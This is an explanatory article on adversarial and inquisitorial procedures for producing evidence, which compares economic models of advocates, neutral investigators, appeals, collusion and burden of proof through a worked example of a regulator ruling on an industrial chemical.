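# Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures for producing evidence

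## The two procedures and what it means for one to be better

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures are two ways of getting evidence to someone who must settle a question without knowing the facts. In an adversarial procedure, the people who stand to gain or lose find and present the evidence, as the two sides do in an American civil trial. In an inquisitorial procedure, an official with no stake in the result investigates, as an investigating judge does in France after a serious crime. The distinction goes back to twelfth-century European law, where it depended on how a case began. A private accuser had to start an adversarial proceeding, while a court could open an inquisitorial one itself. Later medieval lawyers extended the distinction to the judge's role in finding facts, which is the sense that interests economists. Since the 1980s, they have modeled the two procedures as rival ways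 to produce information for regulators and arbitrators as well as courts.

Suppose a regulator must rule on an industrial chemical without knowing how much harm it does. The regulator can widen the chemical's permitted use, ban it, or keep the present limits. It is the decision maker, a term that covers any judge, arbitrator or official who must choose without knowing the facts. An interested party gains from one particular decision, whatever the facts are. Here the interested parties are the chemical's manufacturer, which gains from wider use, and a rival firm that sells a substitute, which gains from a ban. An advocate is an agent hired or rewarded to find evidence for one side only, such as a toxicologist whose fee depends on the chemical's approval. A neutral investigator, such as a toxicologist on a fixed salary from the regulator, looks for evidence on both sides and has no stake in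 the outcome.

The two procedures differ in who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties with a stake in the decision gather and present the evidence, and the decision maker chooses between their cases. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision maker, or a neutral investigator acting for it, gathers the evidence. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes the same distinction between arbitrators who invite the parties to make their cases and arbitrators who rely on their own investigations.

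### Searching, reporting and deciding

Someone must search for evidence, someone must report what the search found, and someone must decide. In the chemical case, the manufacturer's toxicologist runs the tests, the manufacturer chooses which results to submit, and the regulator rules. An adversarial procedure leaves searching and reporting to the same party, which has a stake in the outcome, so it can search thoroughly and then withhold some of what it found.

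The procedures can also differ at the deciding stage, even when all the facts are already before the court. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, give the example of antitrust trials over mergers, where opposing economists each build a model to predict prices after the merger. The tribunal has to pick the more credible model, although it could not have built either. A court could instead appoint a neutral expert to interpret the evidence. Froeb and colleagues describe this as probably the most common proposal for reforming American justice.

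Real legal systems mix the two forms. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, conclude from the comparative law literature that no purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial system exists. The United States leaves most evidence to the parties, but a driver who contests a minor traffic charge in New York City appears before an adjudicator who questions the witnesses and also acts as prosecutor. In France, an investigating judge must look for evidence both for and against the suspect, but if the case goes to trial, prosecution and defence argue it before other judges. Few French criminal cases involve such an inquiry. In 2005, investigating judges took on only 33,000 new cases, while French courts gave about 1.1 million criminal rulings.

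An adversarial procedure needs parties with opposing interests. If only the manufacturer appears before the regulator, the evidence comes from someone with a stake, but nobody present gains from bringing up a bad test result. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision maker can seek out evidence, for example by ordering a new test or calling a witness whom neither side wanted. A judge who only questions the manufacturer's witness is not running an inquisitorial procedure, because the judge still depends on what the parties chose to bring.

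### What a party can do with evidence

The comparison depends heavily on whether a party can lie. Evidence is verifiable when the decision maker can check it once somebody shows it, so a party can withhold it but cannot fake it. A laboratory result is close to this ideal if the regulator can have the test repeated. *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo 2002) uses the simplest version, in which a search yields either compelling evidence of the true state of affairs or nothing. Someone who finds evidence can show it or pretend to have found nothing.

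A party can withhold information by being vague. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a seller who says that a petrol's octane content is "at least 70", which may be true and still hide the actual number.

Falsification means presenting evidence as more favourable than it is, usually at some cost to the party that does it. For example, the manufacturer might understate the toxicity its tests found and risk a fine. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) assume that this cost is small for a slight exaggeration and rises as the report gets further from the truth.

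When the evidence does not settle the matter, the burden of proof determines which side loses. The manufacturer bears the burden if the regulator will ban the chemical unless somebody proves it harmless, and the rival bears it if the regulator will widen the chemical's use unless somebody proves harm. Keeping the present limits without proof either way disappoints both firms, but each less than a ruling for the other would.

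### Three measures that can disagree

The most obvious test of a procedure is how often it leads to the wrong decision, but some mistakes are worse than others. Iossa and Palumbo let the decision maker choose between two opposite decisions and an intermediate one, which fits the chemical case well. If the facts call for a ban, society loses *l* if the regulator keeps the present limits and δ*l* if it widens use, with δ greater than 2. This makes caution sensible when the regulator has no evidence and a ban and wider use are equally likely to be right. Keeping the limits then loses *l*, while guessing between the extremes would lose δ*l*/2 on average, which is more.

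The next measure is cost, the total that everyone spends on tests, experts and hearings. Two opposed parties may each pay for the same test. A neutral investigator avoids this duplication but needs a salary and some reason to work hard.

The remaining measure is tilt, the tendency of a procedure's errors to go mostly in one direction, even if they are rare. Froeb and colleagues measure bias in a damages case as the expected award minus the award that the most likely reading of the evidence supports. This difference is zero when errors are random and cancel out. Tilt can come from unequal money or skill, or from the parties' strategies under rules that treat them alike. The second kind is called equilibrium bias, and the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modeled how it arises.

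A made-up case shows how the measures can conflict. Suppose a regulator rules on a hundred chemicals, of which fifty deserve wider use and fifty deserve a ban. When opposed firms supply the evidence, the regulator makes ten mistakes, all in favour of manufacturers, and the firms spend $2 million per chemical. When a neutral investigator supplies it, the regulator makes fourteen mistakes, seven in each direction, at $1 million per chemical. The adversarial procedure produces fewer mistakes, but the inquisitorial one is cheaper and favours neither side. Now suppose that letting a harmful chemical spread does three times the damage of banning a harmless one. The ten adversarial mistakes then do 30 units of damage, and the fourteen inquisitorial ones do 21 plus 7, or 28. The inquisitorial procedure is now better on accuracy too, because all the adversarial mistakes were of the more harmful kind.

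Published comparisons have the same problem. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always reaches a given level of justice at lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas adversarial spending depends mainly on what individuals can afford. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor and find that neither procedure dominates.

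Which procedure is better also depends on whose losses count. Sanesi and Vaccari show that better information can improve the decision maker's choices yet lower the total welfare of everyone involved, because the decision maker ignores the parties' gains and losses. People also care about being heard. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research often finds that people perceive adversarial procedures as fairer, while inquisitorial ones lean more towards finding the truth, although both depend heavily on local rules. The economic models mostly leave out perceived fairness.

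### The benchmark: opposed parties who know everything

The standard starting point for the comparison is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985), which later writers cite by its journal date of 1986. It examines the old belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and finds conditions under which this is true.

Suppose the manufacturer and the rival both know everything about the chemical, either can prove any of it for free, and neither can fake anything. The manufacturer ranks the decisions from wider use at the top to a ban at the bottom, and the rival ranks them in reverse. Suppose also that the full facts justify a ban, but the regulator, on the evidence so far, is about to keep the present limits. The rival prefers a ban, so it shows the rest of the evidence and gets one. If the facts justify wider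 use, the manufacturer shows the rest of the evidence and gets that instead. If they justify the present limits, the manufacturer will use the evidence to prevent a ban, and the rival will use it to prevent wider use. Whatever mistake the regulator is about to make, one of the firms would lose by it and has the proof to prevent it. The regulator therefore makes no mistakes in equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the other does.

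The regulator needs hardly any skill for this, because it can take each piece of evidence at face value and never ask what a party left out. Later papers use the result as a reference point. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, opposed sources with fully verifiable reports lead to the full-information decision in every equilibrium, and *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) cites Milgrom and Roberts for an equilibrium in which at least one of two parties discloses the truth in every state of the world. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) contains a related argument for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side can get at least what full revelation would give it by revealing everything, and since the gains and losses cancel, neither can get more.

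A decision maker can also learn the full facts from a single interested party, but only by assuming the worst that the party's claims allow. The textbook *Game Theory* explains this part of Milgrom and Roberts's work with a buyer who interprets every claim in the way least favourable to the seller, so that "not more than 30% fat" means exactly 30%. Suppose the chemical's harm is low, medium or high, and the manufacturer, appearing alone, shows only that it is not high. A sceptical regulator treats it as medium. A manufacturer whose chemical does little harm therefore has reason to prove that, and the regulator can infer from silence that the harm is high. A naive regulator would estimate the harm as between low and medium, so the maker of a medium-harm chemical would gain from being vague.

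To be suspicious in the right way, the regulator has to know what the manufacturer could have proved and which decision the manufacturer wants. If the parties are opposed, it doesn't need to know either. But Milgrom and Roberts caution that competition does not generally make up for a decision maker's naivety or lack of information unless the parties' interests are opposed enough, and that in some settings neither competition nor scepticism is enough without the other.

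### Where the benchmark stops holding

In the benchmark, a naive regulator always decides correctly after hearing the two firms, so an honest investigator with the same knowledge could do no better. This result rests on four premises: the parties know everything, evidence is free, nobody can fake it, and the parties' interests are truly opposed. Real disputes do not meet all four, which makes the two procedures hard to compare.

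The parties must have opposing interests in whether the particular mistake is made, and general rivalry does not guarantee this. The rival's substitute might, for example, be a close chemical relative of the product under review. The rival would like customers to switch, but it may fear that a ban would draw attention to its own product. In that case, both firms prefer the present limits even if the facts call for a ban, and neither will produce the proof.

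If parties can falsify what they report, a second party can expose the first but can also mislead the decision maker. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding an opposed source helps the decision maker when that source faces a high enough cost of misreporting. But a sufficiently sceptical decision maker can learn almost everything from a single source and do better than with two.

A different problem arises when it is costly to disclose verifiable information. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, a party may then reveal less because it expects others to reveal more, and the decision maker can end up worse off with more parties than with fewer. Evidence is also costly in Daughety and Reinganum's model, where parties pay a sampling cost for each further test or expert opinion.

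The benchmark also assumes that the regulator has no interests of its own. Iossa and Palumbo drop that assumption and let the parties appeal at their own expense. When the parties supply the evidence, a losing firm knows that its opponent would have hidden anything damaging to its own case. The firm therefore has more reason to appeal an unfavourable ruling made without proof, and a decision maker who abused its power is more likely to get caught. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that it makes sense for the parties to supply the evidence where the decision maker has wide discretion, and for an investigator to supply it where the decision maker is bound by fixed rules.

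The premise of full knowledge fails most often, because someone usually has to search for the evidence. Iossa and Palumbo's model shows how this affects the comparison before any appeal. Suppose each search finds proof of the true state with probability μ, and there are two searches under either procedure. If the chemical is harmless, only the manufacturer will show proof of it, because the rival hides whatever it finds. The regulator therefore receives no proof with probability 1 − μ. An honest investigator who makes both searches finds no proof only if both fail, which has probability (1 − μ)². If μ is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 16%. If the regulator keeps the present limits whenever it receives no proof, its expected loss in this case is 0.4*l* with the firms and 0.16*l* with the investigator.

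The investigator does much better in that comparison, but the calculation assumes that the two firms are equally likely to find the proof and that every searcher has the same μ regardless of pay. Shin examines what a decision maker should infer from silence when one side is better informed. Searching also takes effort, and Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask what it costs to get an agent to look for evidence on both sides when evidence for one side may cancel evidence for the other.

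## Why paying for one side can produce more evidence

If the regulator learns that the chemical prevents fires when builders add it to insulation but also poisons fish, it will probably keep the present limits, just as it would if it had learned nothing. An investigator whose pay depends on the ruling then earns the same for two discoveries as for none. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, start from this problem and argue that two advocates can be cheaper than one even-handed investigator. Tirole (1993) set out an early version of the argument in *The Internal Organization of Government*, drawing on his work with Dewatripont.

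### The model

The decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. In the chemical case, A is wider use, B is a ban and the status quo is the present limits. The cause for A is that the chemical prevents fires, and the cause for B is that it poisons fish. Each cause is real with probability α, independently of the other. The regulator should make the matching change if only one cause is real, and keep the present limits if both or neither are. Iossa and Palumbo's model, by contrast, has only one true state, so a second search can confirm the first but never offset it.

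Searching for proof of one cause costs the searcher K. The cause is real with probability α. If it is real, the search succeeds with probability q, and if it is not, there is no proof to find, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. In the examples below, α is 0.5 and q is 0.6, so x is 0.3, and K is 1. For now, nobody can hide or fake proof.

The decision maker makes a change only when it has proof of exactly one cause. If it has proof of both or of neither, it keeps the status quo. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and explains when this rule makes sense. It distinguishes the loss from inertia (keeping the status quo when a change is right), the loss from extremism (making a change when the status quo is right) and the loss from misguided activism (making the opposite of the right change). A failed search lowers the probability that a cause is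 real from α to α(1 − q)/(1 − αq), which is 29% in the example. If the regulator has proof that the chemical prevents fires and a search for harm to fish has failed, the probability that wider use is right is 71%. Widening use is then the better choice unless the loss from extremism is more than 2.5 times the loss from inertia. With no proof at all, keeping the limits is best if the loss from misguided activism is more than twice the loss from inertia.

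The remaining, decisive assumption is that agents receive decision-based rewards: a contract can only set an amount for each possible decision. Agents cannot be paid for effort, because nobody can observe how hard they searched. They cannot be paid for evidence either, because it is hard to describe in advance what would count as a good find. Tirole's example is a plaintiff's lawyer, whose fee depends on winning and on the damages awarded, not on the quality of the argument. He adds that voters often judge politicians by what they decided, and that a minister's tenure often depends on how well the ministry's cause has done.

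### Two advocates against one investigator

Suppose the regulator hires one advocate for wider use and another for a ban, and pays each a fee *w* only if its side wins. The advocate for wider use wins if it finds proof and its opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x) when both search. If it does not search, it cannot win. It therefore searches if x(1 − x)*w* is at least K, and the lowest fee that works is

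*w* = K/[x(1 − x)].

In the example, this payment is 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The advocate collects it 21% of the time, so its expected pay is 1, the cost of its search. Neither advocate earns a rent, and the regulator expects to pay 2 in total.

Now suppose a single investigator searches for both causes and receives *w* if the regulator makes either change. With one search, the chance of a change is x, or 30%. With two searches it is 2x(1 − x), or 42%, because the finds sometimes cancel. The second search costs as much as the first but adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of being paid. In general it adds x(1 − 2x), so the fee must be at least

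*w* = K/[x(1 − 2x)].

The payment is 1/0.12, or about 8.3. The investigator receives it 42% of the time, so the expected payment is 3.5. Subtracting search costs of 2 leaves a rent of 1.5. In general, the rent is 2Kx/(1 − 2x).

If x is a half or more, no fee is high enough. At x = 0.6, one search leads to a change 60% of the time and two searches only 48% of the time, so the second search lowers expected pay even before its cost is subtracted. Setting different fees for the two changes, as Tirole's version allows, does not help. The investigator must prefer two searches to searching for A alone and to searching for B alone. Adding these two conditions gives x(1 − 2x)(*w*A + *w*B) ≥ 2K, where *w*A and *w*B are the fees for A and B, so the average fee cannot be lower than the single fee given above.

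| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Fee for each advocate | Fee for the single investigator | Expected total pay, two advocates | Expected total pay, single investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | no fee is enough | 2 | – |

The single investigator costs only slightly more than the advocates when proof is rare, because a search seldom finds evidence for both sides. The difference grows as searches become more productive, so advocates save the most on questions where there is a lot to find on both sides.

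The rent also depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. If the investigator could put down a deposit and lose it whenever the status quo survived, the regulator could recover the rent. A deposit would not help when x is a half or more, since the second search would still make a change less likely.

These figures assume that the investigator commits to both searches at the outset. An investigator that sees the first result before deciding on the second search is harder to motivate. Suppose it earns the same fee for either change and has just found that the chemical prevents fires. The investigator can stop and collect the fee, or pay K to study the fish and face a 30% chance of losing the fee. It therefore searches for the other cause only if the first search fails.

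Changing the three amounts does not solve this. To make the investigator continue after proving A, the contract would have to pay at least K/x more for the status quo than for A. But then finding proof of A could only lower the investigator's pay, so the investigator would not look for it. No decision-based contract signed at the outset can make such an investigator search both sides in every case, whatever the value of x.

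Leaving one side unsearched can make the evidence from the other side worthless. Suppose inertia and extremism each cause a loss of L. Without any searches, the regulator keeps the limits and loses 0.5L on average. If the regulator has proof of fire prevention but nobody has searched for evidence on fish, poisoning is still as likely as not, so widening use is no better than keeping the limits and the proof has no value. Searching both sides lowers the expected loss to 0.32L, a gain of 0.18L. That gain covers the advocates' pay if L is above about 11, but covers the single investigator's pay only if L is above about 19. If L is between those values, the regulator would pay for a full inquiry by advocates but not by a single investigator.

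### Appeals as a check on the decision maker

So far this section has assumed that the decision maker acts properly on whatever evidence it receives, which Tirole calls a strong assumption. Dewatripont and Tirole's second argument for advocates is about decision makers who don't act properly. As Iossa and Palumbo summarize it, advocates provide a check on abusive decisions in both directions.

A single investigator whose pay depends on change will contest a ruling that keeps the present limits despite proof of harm, but has no reason to contest an unjustified change. If the only proof favours a ban and the regulator widens use as a favour to the manufacturer, the investigator is still paid. An advocate for the ban would lose its fee, so it would have a reason to contest the ruling, as well as the proof that could overturn it.

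This protection is incomplete under the cheapest contract. Suppose both advocates find proof and the regulator wrongly widens use. The advocate for the ban has no reason to appeal, because an appeal would only restore the present limits, for which it earns nothing. To make it appeal, its contract must also pay it something when the present limits stay, but then it would sometimes be paid without having searched.

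*Optimal duplication of effort in advocacy systems* (Palumbo, 2006) extends the argument to agents who manipulate evidence. Advocates monitor each other, and in her model this works better than either creating an agency to watch a single investigator or fining agents caught manipulating evidence.

Iossa and Palumbo's model of appeals by the interested parties allows a rough estimate of how much the threat of appeal is worth. Some decision makers are biased and gain V by ruling for the wrong side when there is no proof. They lose R if an appeal succeeds. The losing party pays H to appeal and gains U if it wins, which happens only if the appeal uncovers proof hidden at the first hearing. An honest investigator hides nothing, so an appeal would fail when it reports no proof, and a biased decision maker can rule for the wrong side in every such case.

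Suppose each search finds proof with probability 0.6, half of decision makers are biased, V, R and H are all 1, and U is 10. With an honest investigator, proof is missing in 16% of cases and half of these go to a biased decision maker, so 8% of all rulings are wrong. With the parties supplying the evidence, proof is missing in 40% of cases, but the losing party appeals 83% of the time. A biased decision maker then risks the wrong ruling in only about 15% of the cases without proof, and after appeals about 1.5% of all rulings are wrong. If R were below about 0.67, or H above about 4.3, appeals would not deter biased decision makers, and the parties' concealment would harm the regulator with no offsetting benefit.

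Iossa and Palumbo conclude that when appeals are cheap enough to deter abuse, punishing parties for concealing evidence is never worthwhile. If the parties hid less, an appeal would be less likely to uncover anything, and biased decision makers would abuse their power more often. They also consider an investigator who hides evidence as often as the parties do. If biased decision makers always abused their power, an appeal in the example would succeed 43% of the time when the opponent had stayed silent, but only 30% of the time when the investigator had. The rate is lower for the investigator because the investigator might have hidden evidence that hurts the losing party, while the opponent can only have hidden evidence that helps it.

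### What advocates leave out

Concealed evidence can lead the regulator to the wrong decision. While looking for evidence that the chemical prevents fires, the manufacturer's advocate may find evidence that it kills fish, which it will not report. If the advocate for the ban finds nothing, the regulator keeps the present limits even though the manufacturer's advocate had proof of harm. Tirole therefore expects the status quo to persist too often when advocates gather the evidence.

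He expects a single investigator who can hide evidence to make the opposite error. After finding proof of both causes, the investigator hides the proof of one to show effort. In the example, both searches succeed 9% of the time, and in each of those cases the regulator would make a change it should not make.

Still, Tirole notes that when x is above a half, the regulator gets more effort by letting the investigator suppress whatever it likes. At x = 0.6, an investigator who must disclose everything lowers its chance of a fee from 60% to 48% by searching twice. If it can discard an inconvenient find, searching twice raises that chance to 84%, because the second search can succeed where the first failed. However, the regulator then never learns when the evidence conflicts.

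An advocate who has to hand over a damaging result can still obscure it, for example by burying it in thousands of pages of routine tests. The regulator must then either spend time reading through them or treat the result as missing. Faked evidence is worse, because the other side may have to spend money rebutting it.

When parties plead for themselves, the decision maker also loses control over the reward for searching. It can set hired advocates' fees just high enough to make searching worthwhile, but it cannot choose how much a firm stands to gain. Suppose a firm values its preferred ruling at U, the present limits at U/2 and the opposite ruling at zero. Proof of its cause is then always worth U/2 to the firm, because it moves the decision one step in the firm's favour. The firm searches if xU/2 is more than K, which in the example means that U must exceed 6.7. A manufacturer with billions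 at stake will easily exceed this and may spend far more than the evidence is worth to society. People who fish downstream may each have too little at stake to search at all, and the regulator would then have to pay someone to speak for them.

However, a firm that pleads for itself gains from blocking its rival's victory even when it can't win outright. The cheapest hired advocate earns nothing for a draw, so it stops working once it learns that the other side has found proof.

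### Searching in turn

Beniers and colleagues show how expensive this becomes when a search takes time and finds become public before it ends. They divide the search into two periods. Anyone who found nothing in the first can try again, but with a lower chance of success, because a failed search makes it less likely that the cause is real. In the example, the chance falls from x = 0.3 to x̂ ≈ 0.17.

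Suppose the advocate for wider use finds proof in the first period. The advocate for the ban can now at best preserve the status quo, so it will keep searching only if it is paid at least K/x̂, or 5.8, for that outcome. To keep both advocates searching when neither has found anything, the payment for victory must be twice that, or 11.7. But an advocate then earns 5.8 if neither side finds anything, even if it made no effort. Each advocate expects to receive 5.8 for searches that cost it 1.7 on average, a rent of 4.1. The basic model therefore avoids rents only because neither side learns what the other has found until it is too late to react.

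The regulator might try to avoid the rent by signing new contracts after the first finds. Beniers and colleagues show that both advocates would then put off their work until the second period. The regulator could solve this by hiring a third agent to look for evidence on the losing side after the first find.

Their main proposal is for the advocates to search in turn. The first looks for evidence for wider use and earns K/[x(1 − x)] if its side wins. The regulator then hires the second on terms that depend on what the first has found. If the first has found proof, the second earns K/x, or 3.3, for bringing the decision back to the status quo, and if not, it earns the same amount for securing a ban. Neither advocate receives a rent. In European budgeting, spending ministries likewise argue for more money first, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut.

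In this scheme each side searches for one period instead of two, so the regulator gets less evidence. The regulator could give each side two periods, one side after the other, but the inquiry would then take twice as long. In the example, each advocate would also receive a rent of 0.75, still far less than 4.1, because its fee has to be high enough to keep it searching after a first failure.

Searching for each side's evidence in turn also weakens the case against a single investigator. If the regulator can write the second contract after seeing the first result, it can hire the same person for both searches. Suppose the investigator has proved that the chemical prevents fires. The regulator offers 3.3 if it ends up widening use and 6.7 if new proof of harm leads it to keep the present limits. If the first search failed, it offers 3.3 for a ban and nothing for the present limits. The investigator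 now searches for both causes, and its expected pay is 2, the same as for two advocates. The regulator no longer mistakes conflicting evidence for a failure to search, because the second contract takes the first find into account. The advantage that Dewatripont and Tirole find for advocates therefore requires the regulator to fix the pay before it sees any evidence.

### Pay for evidence, reputation and concern for the outcome

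Tirole shows that if a contract can pay for evidence directly, a payment of K/x for each piece makes one agent as good as two. In the example, this is 3.3 per find, and expected pay is again 2. The case for advocates is therefore weak where the decision maker can specify in advance what counts as a find, as a software company can when it offers a bounty for each security flaw. It is stronger where the value of a find depends on an argument that nobody could have written down beforehand.

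Partisans may still have an advantage when contracts depend on the information provided as well as on the decision. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones under such contracts, especially when they act as advocates. His partisans differ from Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, who have no preference between the decisions until a contract gives them one.

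Concern for reputation narrows the cost gap between a single investigator and two advocates. Tirole admits that he overstates the importance of decision-based rewards, since people close to a decision remember who made a good case as well as who won. Suppose the investigator values each find at *r*, whatever the regulator decides, as a scientist who can publish either result might. This lowers the effective cost of a search from K to K − x*r*. If *r* is 1.67 in the example, the effective cost is 0.5, and the investigator's expected pay falls from 3.5 to 1.75. Two advocates with the same concern would cost 1, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75. It disappears when *r* reaches 3.3, because both procedures then produce evidence without any decision-based reward.

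But an official's reputation may depend on visible results instead of good evidence. Tirole argues that career concerns tend to form around a mission, and that officials may not benefit from a mission that balances several goals. An investigator known for getting chemicals banned may have a better career than one known for finding reasons to leave the rules unchanged, in which case reputation has the same defect as a decision-based reward.

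An investigator may also care about getting the decision right. *Advocates* leaves this out, but *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) considers two advisers who care about the consequences of a decision and cannot be paid. The decision maker can motivate them only through their influence on the outcome. The best rule is to react more strongly to their joint information than it justifies. Relying on the advisers' concern for the outcome therefore saves money but somewhat distorts the decision.

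### When investigators collude

Two agents can check each other only if they do not cooperate. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) examines this problem in a related model where experts can report whatever they like. A decision maker is considering a project that may succeed or fail, and can obtain two signals about it. Each signal is good or bad and is correct with probability θ. The project is worth undertaking only if both signals are good. The experts' pay can depend on their reports and on whether the project succeeds, but nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out.

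A single expert who gathers both signals faces a version of the cancelling problem. The expert earns a reward if they recommend the project and it succeeds, so after one good signal they have little incentive to pay for another that might contradict it. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.3, each signal is right with probability 0.8, and a signal costs 1 to gather. An expert who gathers one signal needs a rent of 2.4, while an expert who gathers both needs 14.3, about six times as much.

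With two experts, the decision maker can compare their reports. It pays for a bad report only if the other is also bad, so an expert who guesses risks being contradicted and earning nothing. The total rent falls to 3.7. But under this contract, the experts can collude by agreeing to skip the work and both report bad news. The decision maker can also cheat when both reports are bad. It owes two fees, but it can save one by bribing an expert to switch to a good report, because the other expert then appears to have been contradicted and receives nothing. Contracts that prevent such deals are more expensive.

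| Who can collude | Total rent, two experts | Rent, one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| The experts with each other, before they gather signals | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Each expert with the decision maker | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| The experts with each other after gathering signals, and each with the decision maker | 23.8 | 14.3 |

In the last row, the contract can no longer use disagreement between the experts. Each expert assumes that the other will do its work, so each has to be paid as if its own signal were the more expensive second one. A single expert is then cheaper, and the decision maker has no second expert to use against the first. If the experts can coordinate their reports after gathering signals but the decision maker cannot bribe them, two experts are better only when the signals are accurate enough. Publishing every report prevents bribery, although the experts can still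 coordinate.

Gromb and Martimort's experts have no preference about the project and have the same contract when they cannot collude, so both can gain by agreeing to report the same thing. Under the basic advocates' contract, by contrast, only one side can win a fee. Opposed advocates could still agree to save the cost of searching, but someone would have to compensate them, since neither earns anything from the status quo.

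The advantage of a single expert also disappears if the decision maker has some chance of learning how a rejected project would have turned out. Gromb and Martimort show that two experts are then better under every form of collusion they consider, because the decision maker can check a bad report against the facts instead of against the other expert's report. A regulator might have this chance if another country permits a chemical that the regulator has banned.

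## Counting silence against the better-informed side

Firms often know a good deal about a chemical before any hearing starts, and the regulator does not have to pay them to find it out. Shin studies this situation, leaving out the effort of searching and comparing procedures by how much of what people already know reaches the decision. In the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1998, he compares two opposed parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. He finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better.

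Each party in Shin's model may or may not know the facts. A party that knows them can prove them or keep quiet, but cannot fake anything. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, describes the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as one between two pieces of biased information and one piece of unbiased information. Shin finds that the two biased pieces are better, although the unbiased piece looks at least as good because nobody has filtered it. He explains that an arbitrator who hears opposed parties can place the burden of proof on one of them, and so learn something even from a hearing that seems inconclusive.

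In Milgrom and Roberts's benchmark, the regulator knows that both firms know everything, so a firm that says nothing must be hiding something. Here a silent party may simply have nothing to show. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, had already studied an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff, and who can check what the two submit but not how much they know. Such an arbitrator would be wrong to assume the worst about a silent party, but also wrong to ignore the silence.

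### A two-state example

The following example simplifies Shin's model to two states and two decisions. A chemical is either harmless and deserves wider use, or harmful and deserves a ban. The two states are equally likely, and the regulator cannot keep the present limits. The manufacturer learns the truth with probability 0.9 and the rival with probability 0.3. A neutral investigator would learn it with probability 0.6, the average of the two.

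If the chemical is harmless, the manufacturer proves it 90% of the time and the rival keeps quiet whatever it knows, so the regulator hears nothing in 10% of these cases. If the chemical is harmful, only the rival would speak, and it has proof 30% of the time, so the regulator hears nothing in 70% of these cases. Silence is seven times as likely when the chemical is harmful. A regulator who hears nothing should therefore put the probability of harm at 87.5% and ban the chemical. Its only mistakes are bans on harmless chemicals that the manufacturer could not prove harmless, which make up half of 10%, or 5% of all cases.

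The investigator learns nothing in 40% of cases, whichever state is true. An empty search is therefore no evidence of which state is true, and the regulator has to guess. Half of these guesses are wrong, so it errs in 20% of all cases.

The firms supply no more proof than the investigator does. They prove harmlessness in 90% of the harmless cases and harm in 30% of the harmful ones, an average of 60%. A regulator who tossed a coin whenever the firms were silent would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as with the investigator. The error rate falls from 20% to 5% only because the regulator interprets silence correctly.

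In general, if the firms learn the truth with probabilities *p* and *q*, the error rates are

(1 − the larger of *p* and *q*)/2 with the firms, and

(1 − the average of *p* and *q*)/2 with the investigator.

The difference is a quarter of the gap between *p* and *q*. If the firms are equally informed, silence is equally likely in both states and the procedures do equally well. An investigator does better than the firms only if its chance of learning the truth is higher than the better-informed firm's.

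| Manufacturer's chance of knowing | Rival's chance of knowing | Wrong decisions if silence counts against the manufacturer | Wrong decisions if silence counts against the rival | Wrong decisions with the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 20% |

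In the working-paper version, Shin describes the source of the advantage in terms of marginal returns, which increase as a party's information improves but not as the arbitrator's does. In the example, suppose the rival's chance stays at 0.3 while the manufacturer's rises from zero. Until the manufacturer's chance reaches 0.3, its extra knowledge does not reduce error. The rival is the better-informed firm, so the regulator takes silence as a sign that the chemical is harmless, and the manufacturer's proof only confirms a ruling it would have won anyway. Above 0.3, the regulator counts silence against the manufacturer, and every further 10 percentage points of knowledge remove 5 points of error. With the investigator, every 10 points of knowledge remove 5 points of error throughout. The regulator therefore gains when a given amount of knowledge is concentrated in one firm.

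### What the second party contributes

In this example, the rival's evidence never changes the ruling. Silence leads to a ban, and so does proof of harm, so the regulator would make no more mistakes if the rival did not take part. So far, the example supports putting the burden of proof on a well-informed party, which the regulator could do with only that party present.

In Shin's model, a party may see a noisy signal of the truth instead of all or nothing, and the adversarial procedure is strictly better, whereas the example allows a tie. Even in the example, a tie requires the firms to be equally informed in every dispute. Suppose that each firm's chance is 0.6 on average, but that in half of all disputes the manufacturer has 0.9 and the rival 0.3, and in the other half the reverse. A regulator who can tell which firm is better informed puts the burden on that firm and is wrong 5% of the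 time. The regulator needs both firms, because each is the only useful source in half of the disputes.

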